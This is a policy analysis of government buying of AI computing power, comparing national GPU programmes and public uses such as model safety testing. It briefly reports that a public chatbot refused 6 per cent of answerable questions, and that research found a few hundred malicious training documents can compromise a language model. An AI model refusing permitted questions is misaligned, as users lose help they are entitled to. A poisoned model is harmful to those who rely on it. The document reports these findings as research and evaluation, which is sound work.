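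A government order for 2027 would not make a factory open sooner, because TSMC and the memory makers already have a customer, Nvidia, that will take almost everything they can produce. Nvidia's supply commitments, mostly promises to buy from such companies, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). That increase is nearly four times the whole AI Arsenal request. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said its supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

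A long public lease can do more for the supply of data centres than for the supply of chips. SemiAnalysis explains that smaller cloud companies use five-year contracts to borrow on good terms, because the tenant's payments cover the loan. These deals typically start at 50 megawatts, enough for about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. Large technology companies sometimes sign as the tenant and pass the computing on to an AI developer, so the cloud company can borrow against the technology company's credit rating, which is stronger than the developer's. A government could do the same for a group of universities. This would add a building and the power to run it, but the GPUs inside would still come from the same limited production. Lenders would offer much less generous terms if the lease had a clause ending it when the legislature stopped funding it.

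COVID-19 vaccines are the best-known case of governments paying for production in advance. Several governments helped companies build manufacturing capacity while trials were still running, and accepted that some of the vaccines might fail. In *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, Castillo, Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) estimated that capacity to make 3 billion courses a year had a global benefit of $17.4 trillion, or about $5,800 per course. They estimated that capacity for another billion courses would have brought a further $576 to $989 per course. Manufacturers were charging $6 to $40 a course.

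That gap explains why public money added so much. Even at the lowest estimate, an extra course of vaccine was worth 14 times the highest price, so a company that considered only its own profit would build far too little capacity. Vaccine makers also risked building a factory for a vaccine that did not work, or opening it after the pandemic had ended. By taking on that risk, governments got factories that companies would otherwise have built later or not at all.

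Nvidia, by contrast, already has a working product and waiting customers, and it keeps about three-quarters of its revenue after the cost of making the chips, so it has strong reasons to expand without government orders. Public uses of GPUs may well be worth far more than the market price, as vaccines were, but nobody has an estimate comparable to the $5,800 a course for vaccines. A country that has vaccinated everyone can also pass its later doses to others, but a government with 10,000 GPUs will usually find work for 10,000 more.

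The comparison with vaccines holds better for Nvidia's suppliers. Memory makers have been through repeated booms and slumps, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) lists future overcapacity among the risks of the current boom. A company that expects a glut in 2029 may build one factory instead of two. A government could promise to buy a fixed amount of memory that year at a minimum price if the market price fell below it. If the shortage lasted, the promise would cost nothing. If the glut came, the government would have to pay for memory that hardly anyone wanted, and would need a plan for using or selling it. Still, this is much closer to what worked for vaccines than ordering finished GPUs during a boom.

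The Pentagon's budget request includes a National Security Investment Fund to address underinvestment in manufacturing capacity, energy systems and other infrastructure, DefenseScoop reports. Spending part of the fund on packaging lines or power plants might increase the supply of computing more than spending the same amount on GPUs. The fund relies on the same reconciliation money that Congress has not approved.

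### Who gains and who loses

In a shortage, chip suppliers gain most from a large public order. An order for 1 per cent of Nvidia's yearly data centre sales costs the government about $4.3 billion. If Nvidia's prices then rise by 2 per cent, the other buyers together pay about $8.5 billion more, twice what the government spent. The real figure would be lower because many customers have already agreed their prices, but a purchase can still cost the public more than appears in the budget, partly because some of the other buyers are public bodies.

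Nvidia would not keep all of the extra money. It forecasts that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, will fall from 74.8 per cent to between 71 and 72 per cent in the next quarter. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs have also led the company to revise its pricing for its next fiscal year. Because memory is so scarce, memory makers are likely to take a good part of any increase.

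Large cloud companies have to pay more for new GPUs, but they also own most of the existing ones, which become more valuable. SemiAnalysis expects cloud companies with many H100s and short contracts to gain the most, because they can raise their rental prices soonest. These companies are also well placed to win public contracts, particularly if the government leases GPUs.

Start-ups are more exposed. In the spring, suppliers could choose their customers and ask for larger payments in advance, and some of the bigger suppliers no longer rented out single servers. This hurts a young company with a few months' money in the bank, even if the average price has barely changed. Smaller buyers as a group have not lost out, since Nvidia's data centre sales to buyers other than the largest cloud companies almost tripled in a year, to $47.5 billion. But that group includes cloud companies that rent their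 GPUs to the leading AI developers.

Universities mostly depend on fixed grants. At the March 2026 rent of $2.35 an hour, $10 million pays for about 4.3 million GPU-hours on H100s. A 2 per cent rise in rent would cut that by 83,000 GPU-hours, enough to run nine or ten GPUs for a year. Any sizeable public cluster for researchers would easily make up for the loss, but a military order would not. Kovac reports that overall federal research funding is due to fall in 2027, so American universities may have to absorb the higher prices with less money.

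Nagar and Eaves note that access to computing is even more limited outside the United States, China and Europe. Poorer countries cannot pay years in advance, and their small orders give suppliers little reason to move them up the queue. During the pandemic, many of them waited for vaccines while manufacturers filled the early orders of rich countries, and something similar could easily happen with GPUs. Open-weight models help somewhat, because a country can run one on far fewer GPUs than it needs to train its own.

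Demand for AI chips also hurts some buyers who do not use GPUs. Fan reports that the cost of memory is already affecting smartphones and notebook computers. The demand has also strained factories that make older types of chip, and left some chip designers with orders they cannot fill, according to *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026). Public orders cause only a very small part of this, since private companies buy most of the chips, but a government that subsidises GPUs during a shortage adds to it.

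### When several governments buy at once

A single government can usually ignore its own effect on GPU prices, but governments buying at the same time cannot ignore their combined effect. Suppose ten governments each order 1 per cent of a year's GPU sales, and each expects its order to raise the price by 2 per cent. Together they raise demand by 10 per cent and the price by about 20 per cent, so a fixed budget buys roughly 15 per cent fewer GPUs than planned. Orders on this scale are plausible, because projects that governments outside the United States supported or arranged made up around 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025.

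The ten governments' orders still increase the public sector's share of GPUs, because private buyers take about 8 per cent fewer under the short-run elasticities used above. If the aim is to give researchers machines to work on, the policy succeeds but costs more than anyone budgeted for. But if each government mainly wants more computing power than its rivals, they may all pay more without changing their ranking.

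Fear of missing out can make a chip shortage worse. SemiAnalysis describes a loop in which rising prices lead cloud companies to order hardware earlier, which tightens supply and pushes prices up again. Governments could do the same, especially if each announcement of a national cluster puts pressure on a neighbour to match it. Some would probably order more than they needed in the hope of getting enough. When the shortage eased, they would cancel orders, leaving the factories that had expanded to fill them with too few customers.

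Countries that buy GPUs jointly stop bidding against each other. The Pentagon official who described the AI Arsenal said that it would "maximize federal buying power", which presumably means that American agencies would stop bidding against each other too. Joint buyers still add just as much to total demand if they order the same number of GPUs. The larger advantage of buying jointly may be in scheduling, because each shipment can go to whichever member has a building ready, so a country whose site is running late does not hold GPUs that another could use.

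## What national computing programmes bought and how they were used

Several governments have already bought or subsidised GPUs on a large scale, some before they knew who would use them. Their experience is the closest thing to a test of buying early, but very few programmes publish how much their chips are used, though most publish how many they have.

### Four families of provision

*Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), the full report that followed their 2024 briefing, sorts public programmes into four families. The last column of this table, which is not part of their scheme, shows who loses money if the GPUs stand idle.

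| Family | What the government pays for | Examples | Who pays for idle GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, general-purpose | Large machines for many kinds of science, including AI | US Energy Department supercomputers; EuroHPC | The government |
| Direct, AI-focused | GPU clusters and support staff for AI work | UK AI Research Resource; US National AI Research Resource | The government, unless partners lend the machines |
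| Decentralised | Networks of smaller sites, public or private | China's municipal data centres; India's Open Cloud Compute | Whoever built the site |
| Market-based | Vouchers or subsidies for commercial GPUs | IndiaAI Mission | The supplier |

A general-purpose machine can be the wrong choice even for a government that doesn't know what it will need. Britain's current national supercomputer, ARCHER2, contains only conventional processors, which suit scientific simulation. Davies and Vipra report that some people now see this as the "wrong bet" because ARCHER2 is poorly suited to AI research. The buyers had a clear use in mind, but demand changed after the purchase, and more careful planning would probably have led them to the same design.

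A government that spent all its computing money on GPUs could eventually run short of training data for some scientific AI models. These models learn from the output of simulations, such as the Met Office's weather simulations, which run on different hardware.

### Isambard-AI

The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the best-documented programme. Its main machine is Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, for which the government promised £225 million in November 2023. The full machine opened in July 2025, 20 months later. Isambard-AI has about 5,448 Nvidia chips, and Dawn, a smaller machine at Cambridge, has 1,024 Intel chips, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Neither number had changed by April 2026.

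The government chose AI research as the broad purpose and left the specific uses to applicants. While Isambard-AI still had only 160 GPUs, the research funding agency UKRI invited researchers to describe how they might use a larger machine and to propose pilot projects (UKRI's *AIRR Expression of Interest to use UK large scale compute*). A first call for short projects followed on 30 June 2025, just before the launch. More than 80 teams had applied by launch day, according to insideHPC's *£225M HPE-NVIDIA ‘Isambard-AI’ Supercomputer Launched in UK* (2025). When a member of Parliament asked in January 2026 whether the department had planned any uses for the machine, Narayan listed the eligible groups and said that more than 350 projects were running.

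University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs* reports that the machine supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year. If all 5,448 GPUs ran without a break, they would supply 47.7 million GPU-hours a year, an average of about 48,000 per project, or five to six GPUs running all year. Since some projects were much larger, most must have used very little. This agrees with Davies and Vipra's interviewees, who said that most researchers have modest needs.

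In an official evaluation, the consultancy London Economics judged the early stage of AIRR a success and called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). About two-fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. A companion report estimates that Britain's public spending on AI computing returns £6 for every £1 spent. The government commissioned both reports, and people who received free computing time have good reason to praise it. A better test would compare successful applicants with those who just missed out, which AIRR's current partial lottery would make fairly easy.

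Buying Isambard-AI before settling its uses seems to have helped. If the government had waited for a list of approved projects, the machine would have opened later, and many of the 1,000 projects would probably not have been on the list. But it had other advantages. Access is free, so low demand was never likely. Bristol had built three earlier Isambard supercomputers, and the small first phase gave staff and users some practice. Researchers had also been short of GPUs for years. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol centre, said in the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* that demand was "all pent up" and grew faster than his team or the government had expected.

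The purchase was also well timed. At the March 2026 contract price of $2.35 an hour, renting 47.7 million GPU-hours on similar chips would have cost about $112 million. Isambard-AI cost roughly $300 million, so three years of heavy use would pay for it at that price, excluding staff and electricity. Nobody could have known this in 2023. Narayan told Parliament that the science department holds no central record of when its partners bought the chips, so it could not reconstruct the timing afterwards.

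### Who gets time on it

AIRR's access rules have changed several times since the machine opened, with no change to the hardware. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes an entry route that offers newcomers up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, enough to run four or five GPUs continuously. A middle route offered applicants 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours over six months. The UKRI document also covers Zenith, a newer machine.

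The largest awards come from calls such as the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026), which closed in July. It offered 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, about a sixth of its annual capacity, in awards of 50,000 to 1.4 million. The largest award equals about 160 GPUs running for a year. SK Telecom's main training run for A.X K1 took up to 2.7 million GPU-hours, so no single award under this call would cover a training run of that size.

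Applicants review proposals from a pool other than their own, so their scores can't affect their own chances. Anyone who doesn't return their reviews on time has their own application rejected. Officials then sort the proposals into three tiers. The top tier gets computing hours first, and a partial lottery decides between proposals when there are too few hours. This process handles many applications with few resources, and the lottery limits the advantage of laboratories with polished proposals. However, applicants must still show previous use of GPUs, which favours teams that already had access elsewhere.

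Companies can apply too, but they have to share the cost. For industrial research, free computing can make up at most 70 per cent of a small company's project costs and 60 per cent of a medium-sized one's. A small company that receives £70,000 worth of GPU time must therefore spend at least £30,000 of its own. The limits are lower for work closer to a finished product.

The government also reserves the right to pause any project to free the machine for "urgent national requirements", which makes Isambard-AI a standby reserve as well as a research facility. Researchers use it for free, so they have little ground to object. The clause has very little downside for the government in normal times. If the government took half the machine for a month, it would gain about 2 million GPU-hours, and researchers would lose a month's work.

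A presentation from ExCALIBUR (2024), a British research software programme, lists "Prioritise fast access over total utilisation" among the aims for Isambard-AI. Researchers testing an idea need a few GPUs immediately, and a completely full machine would make them wait. If the operator keeps 10 per cent of the GPUs free for this purpose, 4.8 million GPU-hours a year go unused by design, which an auditor who looked only at utilisation would call waste.

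### The supercomputer that Edinburgh lost and regained

The government announced a new supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh in October 2023, a few weeks before it promised the money for Isambard-AI. The Edinburgh machine was to be 50 times faster than any existing British machine, according to Scottish Financial Review's *Edinburgh University supercomputer to get £750m* (2025). A new government cancelled about £800 million for it in July 2024, saying that its predecessor had never properly allocated the money, but revived the project in June 2025 with up to £750 million.

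Builders broke ground in Edinburgh for the UK's £750m supercomputer in June 2026 (EPCC, *UK's £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh*, 2026). EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, was still helping to choose the system that autumn and expects it to enter service in the first quarter of 2028 (EPCC, 2026).

If the revived project keeps to this schedule, it will have taken about 32 months. At the same pace, the original would have opened in the middle of 2026. Researchers therefore lost about 20 months of use because of the cancellation, though the later machine should have better chips. The delay arose because ministers disagreed about whether the money existed, and it had little to do with uncertainty about what researchers would do with the machine. Announcing a machine without allocating a budget does not secure any computing capacity. Davies and Vipra's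 interviewees complained that British researchers have to make the case for each new national service because there is no long-term plan.

The revived project sensibly began construction before anyone had chosen the supplier, so the slowest part is under way while the choice of chips stays open. UKRI, which will own the machine, estimated in its tender record that the computer itself would cost £300 million to £330 million including tax, less than half of the £750 million. On 30 July 2026, UKRI took the contract out of the normal procurement process, citing government guidance on national security (UKRI, 2026). This may speed up the purchase, but it will make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the price is good.

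The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* promises over £1 billion to make AIRR 20 times bigger by 2030. The first phase cost £250 million to £300 million, depending on the source. For £1 billion, 19 more phases of the same capacity would have to cost about £53 million each, so the government needs roughly five times as much computing per pound as it got in the first phase. DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex* (2025), the science department's background paper for the roadmap, reports that AI chips improve by about 31 per cent a year. At that rate a fivefold gain takes about six years, provided that prices per chip stay level. The government can therefore afford the target only if it buys much of the capacity near the end of the decade.

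### European and American public machines

The European Union's EuroHPC programme signed the contract for JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, in October 2023, and the machine opened in September 2025. It has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the same type as Isambard-AI's. Its €500 million budget, which includes six years of operation, comes to around €21,000 per chip. Isambard-AI cost about £41,000 per chip, more than twice as much, although its budget may cover different things. Buying four times as many chips in one order presumably also lowered JUPITER's cost per chip.

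EuroHPC pays half the cost of its machines and member states pay the rest. JUPITER's buyers wanted it for both simulation and AI. In 2024, after the JUPITER contract, the EU created its AI factories, which combine supercomputers with advice and training for companies. JUPITER became one in March 2025, and by October 2025 the EU had selected 19. Here too, buying early helped the EU add factories quickly, because many of the machines already existed or were on order.

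Britain has a smaller associated centre, called an antenna, at EPCC. The *Pilot-UK AI Factory Antenna* offers companies and public bodies access to hardware, consultancy and ready-made software, focusing on manufacturing, engineering and health. EuroHPC and the British government share the cost.

The next step is the AI gigafactories, each with around 100,000 advanced chips. By June 2025, the European Commission had received 76 expressions of interest, for sites in 16 member states. These show that many organisations want to build gigafactories, particularly if the public pays part of the cost, but they are much weaker evidence of how many European companies would train large models in them. Each site would have nearly 20 times as many chips as Isambard-AI, and a thousand projects using five or six GPUs each would occupy only about 5 per cent of it.

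The US Department of Energy has the longest experience with general-purpose machines. It plans them five to ten years ahead for work ranging from weather forecasting to nuclear weapons. In October 2025 it announced two AI machines at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago: Equinox, with 10,000 Blackwell GPUs, and Solstice, with 100,000. Nvidia and Oracle are partners in the project.

Four weeks later, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which is meant to speed up science by linking the department's supercomputers, data and AI models. His order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges for the mission to address, so the department chose its chips before it had the list. This is a modest example of buying computing power before deciding how to use it, because the department's 17 national laboratories already had plenty of work that suited GPUs. Equinox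 was due to open in the first half of 2026, so even if it opened on time, its record is too short to judge.

### Brokered access in the United States and India

The NAIRR pilot, which opened in January 2024, bought almost nothing and relied on computing that federal agencies and companies already had. The first 35 projects received their awards that May. Davies and Vipra put the federal contribution at $30 million and the private one at $80 million, so companies and other partners supplied almost three-quarters of the total.

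This protected the government from owning idle machines, but it let donors decide the size of the programme. Nagar and Eaves' estimate of about 5,000 H100s is slightly less than the capacity of Isambard-AI alone, for a country with five times Britain's population. Donating cloud credits cost companies fairly little in 2024, when suppliers had spare GPUs, but would have cost them far more in spring 2026, when paying customers were queuing. Researchers who depend on donated capacity are therefore likely to lose it in a shortage, when they have no affordable alternative.

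Donated credits also influence what researchers learn to use. A doctoral student who builds a project around one company's cloud may keep using it for years. The pilot reduces this problem by offering several suppliers. It also runs outreach for smaller and lesser-known universities, and it has probably spread access more widely than a single large machine would have, since students can use cloud credits anywhere. But the number of projects does not show how many the pilot made possible, because some would have found computing elsewhere.

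India also avoided buying GPUs. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, put the IndiaAI Mission's budget at Rs 10,000 crore, or about $1.14 billion. The cabinet approved this budget in March 2024, and about half of it is for computing. The government invites cloud companies to offer GPUs at agreed prices, approved users choose what they need, and the mission pays up to 40 per cent of the bill. Late in 2025 officials counted more than 38,000 GPUs in the scheme.

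That number counts the GPUs suppliers have offered, so it can't be compared directly with Isambard-AI's 5,448. If nobody rents a GPU, the supplier bears the cost and the government pays no subsidy. The government also doesn't have to guess which chip researchers will want. In return, it gives up some certainty of supply, since a supplier with better-paying customers has little reason to offer more GPUs at the agreed price. The scheme is therefore more a discount for users than an advance reservation, and it hasn't tested whether India's uses would have justified buying early.

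Singh and Sengupta, of the consultancy Accenture, warn that India may build the inputs for AI without getting the results it wants. In their model, a country's control over its own AI models depends partly on its data capacity multiplied by its computing capacity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If computing capacity is 0.8 and data capacity is 0.2, the product is 0.16. Raising computing to 1 increases it only to 0.2, while raising data to 0.4 doubles it to 0.32. They chose this relationship and did not measure it, but their concern is reasonable, because GPUs will do little for a language such as Santali if hardly anyone has collected text in it.

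### Idle data centres in China

China provides the clearest evidence of waste. After ChatGPT appeared, local governments encouraged a rush to build AI data centres, and companies announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024. In March 2025 Caiwei Chen, citing two Chinese media outlets, reported in MIT Technology Review that up to 80 per cent of the newly built computing capacity was unused. Reuters reported in July 2025 that many data centres were running at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity and that officials were planning a national network to sell the surplus.

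At an 80 per cent idle rate, each useful GPU-hour costs five times as much as it would at full use. But the Chinese figures are press estimates with no published method, and 80 per cent is the top of the range, not an average. Demand for GPUs has also grown a great deal since mid-2025, so the idle share may now be much lower.

Many of these projects began before anyone had identified users, which surely contributed to the waste, but other mistakes would have left some of the data centres empty anyway. Developers put many of them in western and central provinces, where power is cheap but users are far away. That distance is acceptable for training but less so for inference, which needs quick responses. Demand then moved towards inference, partly because the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong open-weight models that others could run without training their own. Some of the builders also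 had no experience with AI clusters, and badly connected GPUs are hard to rent out even at low prices.

Local officials had reasons to build data centres regardless of demand. Construction counted as growth while the property market was weak, and each city wanted its own data centre. Davies and Vipra, writing a month before Chen's article, praised China's mix of local freedom and national coordination as evidence that decentralised provision can work. The idle data centres suggest that coordination, at least over how much to build, was much weaker than they thought.

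Isambard-AI also had no detailed list of uses, but it found users quickly. The university that ran it started with 160 GPUs and offered free time on them in a country where many researchers wanted access. The Chinese developers had to find paying customers, often in places with no research community nearby. Having likely users within reach seems to matter more than having a finished plan.

The table puts the programmes side by side. "Not published" means that the main public accounts of the programme give no figure.

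| Programme | Decision | First use | GPUs | Cost | Access | Demand | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI | November 2023 | Mid-2024 for 160 GPUs; July 2025 in full | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | £225 million | Free, by competition | Every call oversubscribed | Not published |
| Edinburgh | October 2023; revived June 2025 | Early 2028 | Not yet chosen | Up to £750 million | Researchers and industry | Not yet known | None yet |
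| JUPITER | October 2023 | September 2025 | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | €500 million over six years | Free for research; special terms for small companies | Not published | Not published |
| Equinox and Solstice | October 2025 | Due from 2026 | 110,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Shared with companies | Laboratories and their partners | Not yet known | None yet |
| NAIRR pilot | October 2023 | May 2024 | Equivalent of about 5,000 H100s | $110 million, mostly private | Free, by competition | Not published | Not published |
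| IndiaAI | March 2024 | 2025 | Over 38,000 on offer, several types | About half of $1.14 billion | Up to 40 per cent subsidy | Not published | Not published |
| Chinese local data centres | Mostly 2023–24 | From 2024 | Many types | No reliable total | Mostly commercial rental | Weak in early 2025 | 20–30 per cent at many sites in 2025 |

### Hours requested, awarded and used

Evidence about demand usually comes from oversubscription figures, which compare the hours applicants request with the hours on offer. DSIT's annex reports that a UKRI AI cluster was "oversubscribed by 350%" in the year before Isambard-AI opened. This could mean that applicants requested either 3.5 or 4.5 times the available hours, in which case UKRI could have awarded about 29 or 22 per cent of the hours requested, respectively.

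Such a figure exaggerates need, because applicants lose nothing by asking for more time, and those who expect a cut will ask for extra. It can also miss need, because researchers who think they have no chance don't apply, and some redesign their projects to suit the hardware they have. According to DSIT, the developers of RETFound, an AI model from University College London and Moorfields Eye Hospital that detects disease from eye scans, had 8 to 16 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs for a month. They reduced their images from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 128 by 128, partly for lack of computing power. This removed about 98 per cent of each image's pixels. A refusal rate would not reflect this constraint, although a few dozen more GPUs might have removed it.

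The university says that every call for access to Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed, while London Economics found that capacity was sufficient to meet demand in the early months it studied. Both can be true, because a call that offers 8 million hours and receives requests for 16 million is oversubscribed even if much of the machine is free that month. Projects also take time to start, and some never use all the hours they are awarded. By the time its evaluation was published in late 2026, London Economics thought that capacity was starting to hold demand back, partly because the government was giving more computing time to start-ups.

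Operators can reallocate some unused computing time. Under UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource*, a group of research fellows shares 6 million GPU-hours over three years. UKRI and the science department monitor how much each fellow uses, and hours that one does not need can go to another. If they published usage figures for all of AIRR, outsiders could see how much awarded time goes unused.

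A shared machine can also have too little time on its newer chips and spare time on its older ones. Bede, a cluster shared by universities in northern England, has both recent Grace Hopper chips and V100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. In August 2026, researchers wanted more time on the Grace Hopper chips than was available, while the V100s had time to spare, according to the University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026). The V100s were still good enough for many kinds of simulation, and the university was urging its researchers to use them. A public body that counts its GPUs without regard to type will overstate what it can offer AI researchers.

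Forecasts of demand are even less reliable. A Technopolis study for the British government, also described by Salmon, estimates the UK's current demand at 33 billion to 40 billion H100-hours a year and projects 1.1 trillion by 2031. Meeting current demand would take 3.8 million to 4.6 million H100s running constantly, more than twice the number OpenAI was using worldwide at the end of 2025. At Colossus's 1.5 kilowatts per chip, those chips would need about 6 gigawatts of power, but DSIT's annex put the UK's AI demand in 2024 at 1.8 gigawatts.

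Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet about 15 per cent of the country's demand for advanced computing. Fifteen per cent of 33 billion hours is about 5 billion, a hundred times what Isambard-AI could supply at full capacity, so the two estimates evidently measure different things. The survey behind the study probably reached too many people who already use the national machines. The survey's finding that just under a third of academic use is on national facilities is more believable, but still likely to be too high. A government should not base the size of a purchase on figures like these. It would learn more by opening a small cluster and watching how quickly the queue grew, as the UK did with its first 160 GPUs.

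### Value capture

Davies and Vipra treat value capture, in which private companies take most of the benefit of public spending, as a central risk of public computing. But their evidence comes mainly from interviews, and they do not describe a programme where value capture clearly happened.

Chip suppliers are the most obvious beneficiaries. McIntosh-Smith valued Isambard-AI's chips at about £25,000 each, or £136 million for all 5,448, which is 60 per cent of the machine's cost. If Nvidia kept three-quarters of that after production costs, as it did on its sales in 2026, it earned around £100 million from the project. That is a lot of public money for one company's profit, but the government received the chips it paid for, and they have since held their value well. If every profitable sale to a government counted as value capture, the term would lose its meaning. Davies and Vipra argue, more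 usefully, that a government can weaken its bargaining position by insisting on specialised AI hardware, which few companies sell.

Companies also use public machines. Anthropic worked on an Isambard-AI project with the Alan Turing Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They found that a few hundred malicious documents in the training data are enough to compromise a language model. The public paid for some GPU-hours, and because the researchers published the result, Anthropic's competitors can also use it to protect their products.

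Prima Mente, a company that studies the early stages of Alzheimer's disease, uses Isambard-AI to train models on blood test data from the National Health Service. If the company alone owned a successful model and sold it to the health service, taxpayers would be paying for a product after supplying the data and computing used to develop it. Whether this would be unfair depends on what else the company invested and on the terms of its agreement. AIRR's limits on free computing ensure that companies pay part of the cost, but they don't give the public a share of any profit.

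India's largest known award went to Sarvam AI, a start-up that builds models for Indian languages. It reportedly received the use of 4,096 H100s, equivalent to a tenth of the GPUs on offer in late 2025, and nearly Rs 99 crore (about $11 million) in subsidies. The government wanted an Indian language model and had few companies to choose from, so giving one company such a large award was not necessarily a mistake. Indians will benefit far more if anyone can download and adapt the resulting models than if they can only buy access from Sarvam.

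Davies and Vipra suggest that users of public machines should publish their findings and share the models they train, while remaining free to sell products based on them. Sharing the model is the more valuable condition because it lets others compete with the original company, but it may deter applicants whose whole business is the model. For them, a public stake in the company is a reasonable alternative. Britain's Sovereign AI fund invests in start-ups and gives them computing time, so the government can profit if they succeed. It could also lose its investment, and officials may be tempted to favour companies the government partly owns when they next allocate GPU-hours.

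The closest to a documented case comes from China's data centre building boom. A project manager told Chen that some developers had never expected to make money from AI computing. They wanted the cheap electricity, land and state-backed loans that came with an AI project, and could profit from these even if the GPUs sat idle. Local governments had rewarded them for building. If the support had depended on the GPU-hours customers used, those developers would have had little reason to build.

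## What public bodies can do with the capacity

GPUs are only one of the things a public body needs to use AI, and often not the hardest to get. The table compares four uses and estimates roughly how many GPUs each would need, assuming chips like the H100.

| Use | GPUs | Other needs | Likely bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a company's closed model | About 350 to 3,500 for 10,000 staff | The developer's agreement; a site with the right security | Model access |
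| Testing a model for danger | About 165 to 1,650 for a week | Access to the model; specialist testers | Model access, then staff |
| Scientific research | Five or six for an average project; thousands for a national programme | Data; help with software | Data and staff |
| Training a public model | From 1,536 for 73 days to 24,000 for four months | Researchers; data; more GPUs for experiments | Staff; power at the largest scale |

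### A company's closed model on government hardware

Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, runs a closed model on a supercomputer it already had. It built the machine, Venado, in 2024 with 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, and scientists used it in its first year for unclassified research on subjects such as new materials and the power grid. In January 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced an agreement to install OpenAI's reasoning models. The laboratory then moved Venado to a classified network and was running o3 there by late August, according to a second announcement from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). Three weapons laboratories share the machine for work on subjects including the ageing of plutonium and safeguards against biological threats.

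In his letter to Congress, Lehane cites Venado as proof that it is worth having computing power in place before it is needed. He has a point. OpenAI had not released o3 when Los Alamos built Venado, so nobody could have ordered the machine for that model. If the laboratory had started looking for GPUs in January 2025, it would almost certainly have waited longer than seven months.

Los Alamos had scientists ready to use its Venado supercomputer from the start, and it had always planned to move the machine to a secure network. The case therefore supports buying general-purpose machines for institutions that already have plenty of work for them, but it is much weaker evidence for buying GPUs before anyone knows who will use them. The move also took Venado away from unclassified research, though the laboratory planned another AI machine for basic science in 2026.

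The Venado case also doesn't show what would happen if a company did not want to supply its model. OpenAI was willing, and installing the model still took seven months. By the time Los Alamos announced that o3 was running, OpenAI had released its successor, GPT-5, to the public. The newest versions of ChatGPT in May 2026 required Grace Blackwell chips, which Venado lacks. A government that wants to keep up needs an agreement that covers later models, and it should make sure it can still use the installed copy if it falls out with the company.

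The number of GPUs an agency needs depends mostly on how heavily its staff use the model. OpenAI does not publish the size of its models, but suppose one has a trillion parameters and each takes up one byte. The parameters would fill the memory of about 11 of Venado's chips, and a working copy might need 16 to leave room for users' requests. Venado could hold 160 copies. If 10,000 staff each use 100,000 tokens in an eight-hour day and a GPU handles 100 tokens a second, the agency needs about 350 GPUs. If staff hand more of their work to AI agents and use ten times as many tokens, it needs 3,500, somewhat more than Venado has.

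### An open model for routine public services

A public body with a simpler task may need neither a closed model nor a large cluster. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (Branco, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative to the chatbot that helps people find their way around more than 2,300 public services on Portugal's government website. A large technology company provides the official chatbot. The researchers, who worked with the agency responsible for the website, used an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters that they had adapted to Portuguese. For each question, their system searched the government's web pages and gave the model the most relevant ones.

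On a scale of 0 to 5, their chatbot scored 4.14 for direct questions and 3.97 for wordier ones, against 4.02 and 4.01 for the official service. The two are about equally good on these figures, but the marks may favour the researchers' chatbot because they marked the answers with Llama 3.3 70B, the same model they had built their own from. Their chatbot also refused 6 per cent of the questions it should have answered.

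In one test, a language model ran on ten of Nvidia's L40 GPUs, which are much less powerful than the chips in a frontier cluster. With 100 people using it at once, nearly everyone got 100 tokens, or about 75 words, within 30 seconds. With 500 people, some waited almost a minute and a half. Few citizens would wait that long for a short paragraph, so a busy national service might need 50 such GPUs. That is still a small purchase, which a ministry could probably make when the need arose instead of reserving a share of a national cluster years ahead.

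### Testing models for danger

Safety testers check whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. If they test through a company's API, they need hardly any GPUs of their own because the company runs the model. But an API does not normally let them study the model's internal workings or retrain it to see what it can do without its safeguards. They need the model's parameters to do either, and only the developer can supply those if the model is closed.

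Suppose testers give a model 1,000 tasks and allow ten attempts at each, with a million tokens per attempt. At 100 tokens a second per GPU, about 165 GPUs can finish the test in a week.

Testers may soon need much more computing power. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) argues that some recent models keep improving when they get more computing power per task than they had in training, and that this makes dangerous abilities much harder to test for. A model that looks safe with a million tokens per attempt could be dangerous with ten million. Testing it with ten million would take 1,650 GPUs for the week. This is a good reason to reserve capacity for testers. They would need most of it only when a company had a new model ready, so other researchers could use it the rest of the time.

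Government institutes and outside researchers can already do useful work on public machines when they do not need a company's model. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners could study the effect of malicious training data on Isambard-AI because they trained their own models for the experiment. Access to the leading closed models is harder to get. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all small organisations, do some of the strongest independent testing, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, but they depend on whatever access they can negotiate, and free GPUs would not change that.

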